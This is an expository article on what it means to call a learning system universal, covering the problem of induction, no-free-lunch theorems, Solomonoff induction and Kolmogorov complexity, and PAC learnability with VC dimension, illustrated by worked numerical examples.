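# Formal senses in which a learning system can be universal

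## What it means to call a learner universal

In learning theory, a learner is a rule that turns the data seen so far into a prediction, a hypothesis or an action. Examples include a spam filter and a procedure that forecasts tomorrow's rain from old weather records. Most learners suit one kind of problem, but a universal learner would suit all of them, because the same rule would pick up whatever regularity the data contained, with nothing adjusted by hand.

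The literature gives two seemingly incompatible answers to whether a universal learning rule can exist. The standard lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. Yet in 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that its advocates call universal, and that some of them regard as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) compares the two positions in *Solomonoff Induction*. Sound theorems support both. They conflict largely because "universal" has at least three meanings, and a learner can satisfy one while failing the others badly.

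### Seen data and unseen data

David Hume described the difficulty in 1748, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, using the example of bread. Bread of a certain look has always nourished the people who ate it, but logic does not compel the conclusion that the next loaf will, since "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change" (Hume Texts Online). Experience cannot justify the conclusion either, because anyone who argues that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far assumes what they are trying to prove. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. A case for the uniformity of nature must be either a priori or empirical, but a priori reasoning cannot establish a claim whose opposite is conceivable, and empirical reasoning is circular.

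*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows the same gap in arithmetic. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. The sixteen unobserved inputs can each take any of nineteen values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. For each possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions have that value. Most people would predict 0, because the output has equalled the input each time. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18, also fits all three observations and maps 0 to 9, so the observations alone cannot decide between the two rules.

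A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one continuation of the data over others that fit equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in this form in 1980. Gordon and desJardins, who quote his definition in a 1995 survey, divide bias into representational and procedural kinds. A learner that can express only straight lines has a representational bias, since it cannot represent the cubic rule, while one that can express both rules but tries the line first has a procedural bias. A learner needs some bias to generalise from data. If it treats all 19¹⁶ surviving functions as equally likely, it still gives each value at 0 a chance of 1 in 19, just as it did before the first observation. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result.

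Even if every inductive inference needs some assumption about the world, it does not follow that they all need the same one. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of making this faulty inference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, build on Sober's point by arguing that many standard algorithms take as inputs both the data and a set of assumptions that the user supplies afresh for each application. This is a reasonable account of how people use such algorithms, but it does not apply to a universal learner, which has no user to supply assumptions and must rely on its initial bias in every application.

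### Four blanks

The claim that a learner "can learn anything" is too vague to be true or false. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point about the opposite claim, that no universal learner exists, because its truth depends on the learning problem, which methods count as possible, and what counts as performing well. The learner's resources matter too, so a claim of universality needs to specify the task class, the standard of success, the competitors, and the limits on data and computation.

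The task class is the set of problems, functions, sequences or environments that a claim of universality covers. If the class contains every function on the numbers 0 to 18, no learner can guarantee the right value at 0 after observing the values at three other inputs. But if it contains only the straight lines ax + b, calculated modulo 19, there are just 361 functions, and observations at any two different inputs determine the other seventeen values.

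A standard of success can be strict (name the exact value), lenient (do better than chance) or long-term (be right eventually, with no deadline). Most of the theory uses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. For learners that forecast in probabilities, the usual choice is the log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the learner gave probability p to the actual outcome. The loss is one bit if p was one half, ten bits if p was 1 in 1,024, and infinite if the learner had declared the outcome impossible. Losses add up over a run of predictions.

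A comparative standard of universality judges a learner against a set of competing rules. No learner can do as well as every conceivable rule, because one of them has the answers written into it. Ebtekar and colleagues exclude such rules because nobody has access to them; their example is a predictor whose code contains next year's sporting results. Which rules to exclude is a real question, and the answer differs between theorems.

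Limits on data and computation can make a claim trivial or hopeless. A learner that sees all nineteen values can "learn" every function in the class by memorising them. But a table that stores a separate answer for every combination of one hundred yes-or-no features needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. A guarantee that holds in the limit of endless data may not cover the first million observations.

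### Representing, succeeding and competing

Expressive universality is the ability to represent or compute every function in a very large class, whether or not a learner could find that function from data. A lookup table with nineteen rows has it, because someone who knows the function can write any of the 19¹⁹ possibilities into the table. But after the three observations, only three rows are filled, and they give no information about the other sixteen. Neural networks also have a form of expressive universality. The universal approximation theorems establish that they can approximate a very wide range of functions as closely as one likes. Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to explain the success of networks this way, as people often do, since histograms, which are little more than lookup tables with wide rows, have an equivalent property.

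A learner is universally reliable if it succeeds, by a stated standard, on every task in the class. No learner can do this for the nineteen-number problem when all functions are allowed and an exact answer is required, because nineteen values at 0 are still possible and a learner can name only one. It may be possible over a class with more structure. Sterkenburg defines a version for endless sequences of 0s and 1s, where a predictor is universally reliable if its probabilities converge on the correct next bit for every sequence that a computer program could generate.

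Universal optimality means doing nearly as well as every competitor in a stated class, whatever data arrives. We measure this by regret, the extra loss a learner suffers compared with a given competitor on the same data. To extend the same example, suppose the class contains two forecasters. For each input, the first gives probability 0.9 to the value under the rule "output equals input" and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other eighteen values. The second does the same with the cubic rule.

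A learner can hedge between them with a prior, which is a set of starting weights, here one half each. Its forecast is the weighted average of the two forecasts. After each outcome it revises the weights by Bayes' rule: multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability which that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights again sum to one. The observations at 4, 8 and 11 leave the weights equal, because both forecasters predicted them equally well. If the value at 0 then turns out to be 0, the weight on "output equals input" jumps from 50% to 99.4%. (Bayes' rule is not a learner by itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that without a prior its output is simply undefined, and the prior is where the inductive bias goes in.)

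This mixture's regret is at most one bit, with no assumption about the true function. The probability it gives to a whole run of outcomes is the average of the two forecasters' probabilities, so it is at least half of either one, and halving a probability adds exactly one bit of log loss. In general, a competitor with starting weight w can beat the mixture by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the data sequence is and however it is chosen. The same proof covers an infinite list of competitors if their weights sum to at most one.

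If the true rule is "output equals input", the forecaster who backs it loses 2.4 bits in total over the sixteen unseen inputs and the mixture loses 3.4, while a learner that spreads its probability evenly over all nineteen values loses 68. If instead the true function agrees with neither rule at any of the sixteen inputs, both forecasters and the mixture lose about 120 bits each. The mixture then has zero regret but does much worse than uniform guessing, which still loses 68. The mixture is optimal relative to its two competitors in both cases, but it is reliable only in the first, because this kind of guarantee is only as good as the best competitor in the class.

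There is still a good argument for aiming at optimality. Reliability on every sequence that a program could generate is a strong property, but calling it universal assumes that the world produces only such sequences, and Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate. Optimality instead restricts the prediction methods that the learner is compared with. Whatever nature does, any method that people can devise is plausibly one that a computer could carry out. Sterkenburg likens this move to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but hoped to show that it succeeds wherever any method would.

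### Machines and programs

Both approaches depend on the idea of what a program can do, which Alan Turing made precise in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine what the head writes and where it moves next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "fixed procedure" is an informal notion, but Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, observe that all serious attempts to make it precise have led to the same class of problems. A task is computable if some Turing machine performs it and always halts with an answer.

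A universal Turing machine takes as input a description of any Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and does what that machine would have done. An ordinary computer would be universal in this sense if its memory could grow without limit. This universality is only expressive, because the machine can run any computable learner but learns nothing until someone supplies a program.

Some programs run forever, and the halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the result. This matters for universal learning because it means that a computer can list all programs, but cannot list exactly those that always produce an answer.

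Because the programs form a list, a mixture can in principle cover all of them, with smaller weights for longer programs. A universal prior is a starting distribution that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class of all programs. According to Vitányi's summary of Solomonoff's central result in *A General System for Machine Learning*, one such distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, although it is itself incomputable.

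### A million zeros and a million coin flips

Program length also gives a way to measure how much pattern a string of symbols contains. Fix a universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A fair coin, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, is as likely to produce a string of one million zeros as any particular record of one million flips. Each has one chance in 2 to the power of a million. But the complexity of the zeros differs greatly from that of a typical record. A short loop prints the zeros, and besides its fixed code the program needs only the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. A record of actual coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

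*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives the proof in one line, by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of strings that a program can shorten by more than c bits is below 1 in 2ᶜ. For c = 20 that is less than one string in a million, so nearly every record of a million coin flips needs a program of at least 999,980 bits. The phrase "a million coin flips" is short, but it is not a description in the required sense, because it fits every possible record. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point about "a random thousand digit number".

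No program can compute K for every string, because of the halting problem. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its K. Proving that no shorter program prints it would mean running all the shorter programs to see what they print, but some of them never halt, and there is no general way to tell which.

The definition depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the complexity of x on U and its complexity on V differ by at most c. The proof uses an interpreter for V's programs, written in the language of U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x, so the complexity on U exceeds the complexity on V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the bound in the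 other direction.

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x, so for a fixed pair of machines it becomes a smaller share of the total as strings grow longer. But Sterkenburg points out that if one picks the string first and the machines afterwards, the difference can be arbitrarily large, which is why the choice of machine remains in dispute.

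## No-free-lunch theorems

A learner that starts by treating every function as equally likely gains nothing from data, as in the nineteen-number example. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to every learner. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, each learner does exactly as well on unseen cases as random guessing.

### A proof by counting

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner sees its values at m of them. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the value at one more input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever value we choose. The example from Ebtekar and colleagues has n = k = 19 and m = 3, which gives 19¹⁶ and 19¹⁵ functions.

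A learner that sees only the data has to give the same answers for all 19¹⁶ functions, because they all produce the same data. Its answer at 0 is therefore right for one function in nineteen, and so is its answer at any other unseen input. This holds for a learner that picks the simplest rule, one that picks the most complicated rule, and one that always answers 7. The spread of scores is also the same for all three. Each gets all sixteen unseen values right for exactly one function and all sixteen wrong for 18¹⁶ functions, which is 42% of the total.

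Testing a guess on fresh data does not improve its predictions at untested inputs. Suppose a statistician picks functions at random from those that fit the existing data, checks each one at four more inputs, and keeps the first that passes. About one in 130,000 will pass. But the chosen function's values at the remaining twelve inputs are still random, so each has a 1 in 19 chance of being right.

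Choosing from a small set of rules does not help either, although a rule from a small set is less likely to fit the data by luck. One of the 361 straight lines fits the three observations, but so does one of the 361 cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the cubics seem tailored to the data only to someone who already prefers lines, and that without this preference neither set has an advantage over the other.

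No-free-lunch results also hold when the learner gets feedback after every guess. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, someone predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in the remaining one.

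### Wolpert's theorem for prediction

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result that allows for noise. In the version for yes-or-no labels, each input x has a probability p(x) of carrying the label 1. The learner sees some labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling other inputs. Its off-training-set error is the probability that this rule mislabels a new input that was not among the examples. The theorem states that, for every learner, every number of examples that leaves some inputs unseen, and every distribution over the inputs,

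average off-training-set error = 1/2

where the average covers the possible samples and all possible targets, with each p(x) independently uniform between 0 and 1. The proof resembles the counting argument. The examples carry no information about p(x) at an unseen input, and its average there is one half, so either label is wrong half the time.

It follows that if one learner beats another on some targets, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert's best-known illustration uses cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learners. Cross-validation trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the part held back, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one with the most errors, does equally well on Wolpert's average.

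The theorem assumes a loss that weights all possible errors equally, such as the number of mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem can fail for other losses.

### The theorem for search

A year later Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for algorithms that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function. Such an algorithm evaluates the function at one input after another, and chooses each new input in the light of the values so far. Let d be a sequence of m observed values. Then for any two algorithms a and b,

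Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over all functions f from a finite set X of inputs to a finite set Y of values.

For a deterministic algorithm, the proof is again by counting. The sequence d determines which m inputs the algorithm visits and the function's values there. The function can take any value at the other inputs, so exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions produce d, whichever algorithm we use. Any score that depends only on the observed values therefore has the same average over all functions for every algorithm. On average, an algorithm that always climbs uphill finds the highest point no faster than one that always goes downhill.

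The theorem's measure of effort includes only visits to new inputs, not repeat visits or computing time. The theorem also concerns only average performance. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it slightly on many.

### What the uniform average assumes

Both theorems give every possible target equal weight. This is a strong assumption rather than a neutral way to express ignorance, because it makes the values at different inputs independent. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the colour of the sky in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform average over possible colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who describe the uniform case as "a uniformly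 random universe, in which learning is impossible".

The theorem for search also holds under some weaker assumptions. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the inputs of any member always gives another member. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well by every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

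For example, four of the sixteen functions that assign 0 or 1 to four inputs take the value 1 exactly once. Those four form a closed set, and every algorithm needs 2.5 evaluations on average to find the 1. If we add one function that takes the value 1 twice, the set is no longer closed, because the five other functions with two 1s are missing.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended this to functions with unequal probabilities. They put two functions in the same block if each value occurs the same number of times in both. All search algorithms perform alike if and only if the functions within each block are equally likely, a condition known as block uniformity. Different blocks can have different probabilities.

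The condition is necessary. Suppose f and g share a block, so that g is f with its inputs shuffled, but f is more likely. One algorithm can visit the inputs in their usual order and another in the shuffled order, so that the second gets the same list of values on g as the first gets on f. If the score is 1 for this list and 0 for any other, the first algorithm has the higher expected score, because f is more likely than g.

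Few realistic assumptions meet these conditions. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions in the four-input example, only 31 are closed. Limiting how steeply a function can change between neighbouring inputs is enough to break closure. But without closure, we know only that some algorithm has an advantage on some score, and it may be tiny.

Block uniformity is necessary and sufficient for all search algorithms to perform equally well on average, but it does not prevent a learner from predicting unseen labels. Suppose the target is either 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, with equal probability. Each function is alone in its block, so the condition holds, yet a learner that has seen one label can predict all the others.

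### Learning to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience of past tasks cannot supply the missing bias either, because the counting argument also applies to a series of tasks. Suppose a learner faces a series of nineteen-number tasks and eventually sees the complete function for each. There are 19¹⁹ possible functions, which we can number. The series is then a function from each task's position to the number of its target function, and predicting the next task means predicting an unseen value of that function. Even after a thousand complete tasks, the series consistent with them are divided equally among all 19¹⁹ possibilities for the next one.

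The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to track records. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives an example in which Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will now start to win. The two rules do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible continuations, even if Jones has only ever searched at random.

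Evolution cannot create an initial bias from nothing either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the nineteen numbers. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose output equals that input survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every function in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will pass the fourth test, the same rate as on the first day.

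A small initial bias greatly changes the result. Suppose 1% of the original creatures always output their input, while the rest are spread evenly over all functions. After three days, the creatures that output their input make up 98.6% of the population, and nearly 99% of the survivors pass the fourth test. So selection can amplify a bias quickly, but the bias has to exist first. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry provided the initial bias, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

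### Three readings

Wolpert originally concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He answered the objection that real problems are not uniformly distributed by arguing that the algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. He therefore held that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this defence because the second average is also uniform, only one level higher, and so needs the same justification as the first. They also see no reason why the world should have an objective distribution of learning problems. In his more modest 2020 account, Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and does not take the theorems as a reason to believe that real problems are uniformly distributed.

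A weaker reading, which does not depend on an average, is that every learner needs assumptions. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it performs badly while another such learner performs well. In the nineteen-number problem, we can choose a function that differs from the learner's answer at every unseen input. A second learner with that function built in will get every value right. The theory of PAC learnability has a version with an explicit sample size. The weaker reading rules out universal reliability over the class of all functions, but not universal optimality, which can exclude rivals with built-in answers from the comparison.

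Other researchers dismiss the theorems because the real world is not random. Rathmanner and Hutter call it "massively structured" and say that denying this would make general learning futile, contrary to experience. That is a good reason to reject the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it does not remove the need for assumptions. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure alone cannot justify an algorithm, because the algorithm has to match the particular structure present. For example, the line and the cubic are both highly structured, but they have different values at 0. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly argues that reasonable assumptions defeat the specific theorems, but that the choice of a procedure for selecting those assumptions also needs support.

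### Learners that take a model as input

The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms also take as input a model, such as a set of candidate rules, that expresses the user's assumptions. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives.

In a simple version of cross-validation, we train M candidate learners on half of n examples and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the other half. If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chosen learner's expected error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln M / n). With 1,000 candidates and 100,000 examples, this is 0.8 percentage points. By the same proof, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors, has an expected error within 0.8 points of the worst candidate's.

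These bounds hold for every target, so they must be compatible with Wolpert's tie. The explanation is that anti-cross-validation can win only when all the candidates are about equally good, and then by at most 1.7 points. When the candidates differ widely, cross-validation wins by a wide margin. Under Wolpert's uniform average the first case is typical, because the best and worst of any thousand candidates both have an error close to one half. (The bounds also count errors on inputs already seen, but this makes little difference when possible inputs are plentiful. With forty yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, it changes the expected error by less than one in a million.)

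Wolpert objects that such bounds fix the target and average over the data, whereas a user knows the data and wants to learn about the target, which requires a prior over targets. He is right that the bounds do not show which method will do better on a given set of data. But if one method can do much better than another and only slightly worse, that is some reason to prefer it. Wolpert himself speculates that such an asymmetry might eventually justify cross-validation.

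*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this justification as relative to the model, and denies that any model has an absolute justification. If the user chose the model because of earlier evidence, that inference relied on assumptions of its own, and trying to justify those leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Deep learning is a harder case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that a neural network can represent almost any function, so the model itself has little bias. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, so the algorithm can't be cleanly separated from its assumptions.

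### A prior that favours compressible targets

Lattimore and Hutter keep the average but change its weights. Their prior gives a target more weight if a short program can output its labels, in line with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They first prove that some learner has an expected error below one half under this prior, at least when the set of inputs is large and the labels of all but a fixed number of them are known.

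The proof uses a simple learner. If every known label is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest, and otherwise it always makes the same guess. The target "1 everywhere" has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed level as the number of inputs grows, while the probability of each other target that fits the same labels shrinks towards zero. This gives the learner a small advantage, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

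Their second result is much stronger. It concerns a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the known labels. Suppose there are N inputs, a small random fraction θ of them have known labels, and the shortest program for the target's labels has K bits. Then the learner's error rate on the other inputs is at most roughly

2K / (θN)

With a million inputs, 100,000 known labels and a target that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 2%. If the labels are random, describing the target takes about as many bits as there are inputs, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

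The labels must also come from a broad sample. Lattimore and Hutter label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with its first bit. If the learner sees labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for all the others. A random choice of strings would probably reveal the pattern. No program can carry out this method exactly, because finding the simplest function means finding shortest programs.

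Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it does not prefer one kind of structure to another. Wolpert replies that they have simply assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorems. This fairly describes their first result, but their second applies to each target separately instead of averaging over targets, with a guarantee that weakens as the target becomes more complex. The learner must still fail on most functions, since most are incompressible.

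The same prior helps much less with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. These functions are simple because a program needs only the position of the 1, which takes about 20 bits for a million inputs. If every position is equally likely, any algorithm must try about half the inputs on average, because finding a 0 rules out only the input tried. The prior gives these functions enough weight that any algorithm's expected search length grows in proportion to the number of inputs, though the constant may be very small.

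## PAC learnability and universal consistency

Lattimore and Hutter's error bound holds for each simple target individually, without averaging over problems. Much of learning theory consists of guarantees like this. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the best-known kind, which no learner can meet for all functions. Weaker standards let the required number of examples depend on more features of the problem, and some learners meet the weakest standard on every problem.

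### Probably approximately correct

A learner's random sample usually misses some rare cases, and through bad luck it may be unrepresentative altogether. Valiant illustrates both problems with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, you learn almost nothing about the rest from a small sample. But if there are only S types, in whatever proportions, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to find types that make up all but at most a fraction 1/h of the urn, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws.

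Valiant used the single number h to limit both the size of the error and the chance of failure. Later versions use two numbers, ε and δ. In the version of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, the task class H is a set of rules that label each input 0 or 1. An unknown rule from H supplies the labels, and the inputs come independently from an unknown probability distribution. The learner's error is the probability that its answer mislabels a new input from the same distribution. The class H is PAC learnable, short for "probably approximately correct", if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) such that

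P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every rule in H and every distribution, whenever the learner has at least m(ε, δ) examples. The number of examples can depend on ε and δ, but not on the rule or the distribution.

For example, suppose that a seed germinates only within some range of temperatures, and that a learner sees results for seeds at random temperatures. It reports the narrowest interval that contains every temperature at which a seed germinated. This interval lies inside the true range, so the learner can be wrong only in the gaps at the two ends. Mark off a strip of probability ε/2 just inside each end of the true range. If at least one example falls in each strip, the error is at most ε. All m examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm/2), so the learner fails with probability at most 2e^(−εm/2). This is no more than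 δ if

m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ)

For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 738 examples are enough. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only about 2,900 examples, but lowering the error to at most 0.01%, still with 95% confidence, takes about 74,000.

### The VC dimension

An infinite class can be learnable, as the class of intervals is. Learnability depends on how freely the rules in a class can label a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

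The rules that label points inside an interval 1 and points outside it 0 have VC dimension 2. They shatter the set {1, 2}, because an interval can contain both points, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter any set of three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, which rules out the labels 1, 0, 1.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. One half of the proof uses a lemma of Sauer, Shelah and Perles. If the VC dimension is d, the class can label m points in at most

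C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from m. Intervals reach this limit exactly. On twenty points they produce 211 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings. For a fixed d the count grows only as a power of m, while the chance that a given rule's error on the sample is far from its true error shrinks exponentially. So with enough examples, every rule in the class does about as well on new inputs as on the sample. The learner can then choose any rule with the fewest errors on the sample, a method known as empirical risk minimisation.

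The theorem also has a version with sample sizes. For a class of VC dimension d, the smallest sufficient number of examples satisfies

C₁ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε ≤ m(ε, δ) ≤ C₂ (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the class. The two sides differ by a factor of log(1/ε), and it took decades to close the gap. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, constructed a learner that does without the extra factor, so the lower bound has the right form. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) notes that empirical risk minimisation cannot avoid the factor in general. Bagging can, although it is a much older and simpler method than Hanneke's: it trains on random resamples of the data and combines the results by vote.

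Often no rule in H fits the data perfectly, perhaps because the labels are noisy. Agnostic PAC learning therefore requires only that the learner's error come within ε of the best error in H, under every distribution. In this report's terms, this is a form of universal optimality, with the rules in H as competitors. Finite VC dimension is again necessary and sufficient, but the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving ε requires four times as many examples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) states that empirical risk minimisation is already optimal in this setting.

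The VC dimension does not measure the simplicity of individual rules. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if you take any fixed rule f, however strange, and flip the labels of every rule in a class wherever f gives a 1, the VC dimension of the class stays the same. Learning intervals scrambled this way takes about as many examples as learning ordinary intervals, although nobody would think of using the scrambled ones to predict germination. A low VC dimension is a reason to expect that a rule that succeeds on the sample will also succeed on new inputs, but not a reason to expect that any rule in the class will succeed on the sample.

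VC dimension can also differ from the number of adjustable parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter θ that labels a number x by the sign of sin(θx). Its VC dimension is infinite, because a wave of high enough frequency can produce any labels on suitably chosen points.

The theorem also does not account for computing time, which was central to Valiant's definition. He required the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The functions that circuits of a limited size can compute form a finite class, so a modest sample contains enough information to learn them. Yet Valiant argued that no fast learner could learn them if secure encryption exists. An encryption function is easy to compute with the key, and a fast learner could reconstruct it from examples of encrypted messages.

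### A bad target for every learner

The other half of the fundamental theorem rests on a no-free-lunch theorem about the worst case instead of an average. For any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels from m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs, there are a distribution and a target rule for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

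The proof starts by choosing 2m inputs and making them equally likely. The m examples cover at most half of them. If the target's labels come from fair coin flips, the learner's average error on unseen inputs is 1/2, as in Wolpert's theorem, so its average error overall is at least 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so for some target the learner's average error over samples is at least 1/4. For that target, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample. Otherwise the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which equals 1/4.

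With forty yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the theorem applies to every learner that sees fewer than about 550 billion examples. The figures of 1/8 and 1/7 also understate how badly the learner can do. When there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, the learner's average error on some target is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 100 this is 49.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

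Another learner can succeed on the bad target without having the exact answer built in. If it has a list of 10⁵³ candidate rules that includes the target, 1,000 examples bring its error to 1/8 or less with probability of about 95%. Those rules cover only a tiny fraction of the about 10⁶⁰² ways to label the 2,000 inputs that the proof uses for a sample of that size.

It follows that the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not PAC learnable. Suppose some learner could PAC learn it, and let m be a sufficient number of examples for some ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/7. The domain contains at least 2m inputs, so by the theorem there is a target on which the learner fails with m examples. The same proof works for any class of infinite VC dimension, because such a class shatters some set of 2m inputs and so contains a function that matches any target on that set.

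The bad target depends on both the learner and the sample size m. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, stresses that there may be no single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing as the sample grows. The theorem shows only that, for each sample size, some problem is still too hard. A learner could therefore eventually succeed on every problem, but no single sample size would be enough for all of them.

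### Sample sizes that depend on the competitor

Nonuniform learnability relaxes PAC learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the rule h that the learner is compared with. For every h in the class and every distribution, the learner's error must still be at most ε above h's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a class of yes-or-no rules is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of PAC learnable classes, meaning a union of classes that can be listed as H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on.

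A polynomial can classify a number x by its sign at x. The class of such rules with degree at most n has VC dimension n + 1. If any degree is allowed, the class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. It is still nonuniformly learnable, because it is a countable union of the bounded-degree classes, each of which has finite VC dimension.

The learner that achieves this uses structural risk minimisation. It gives each class Hₙ a weight w(n), with weights that sum to at most one, and picks the rule with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty. The penalty accounts for how far sample error could understate true error, and is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension or a lower weight. The number of extra examples this learner needs, compared with one given the right degree n from the start, grows only with the logarithm of n.

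The method also works when each class contains a single rule. Write each rule as a string of bits in a code where no rule's string is the beginning of another's, and give a rule of length |h| the weight 2^(−|h|). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is 7 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits and 22 points for one of 10,000 bits. As with the mixture of forecasters, the penalty for competing with a rule depends on the rule's initial weight. The bound holds for any code that the user fixes before seeing the data.

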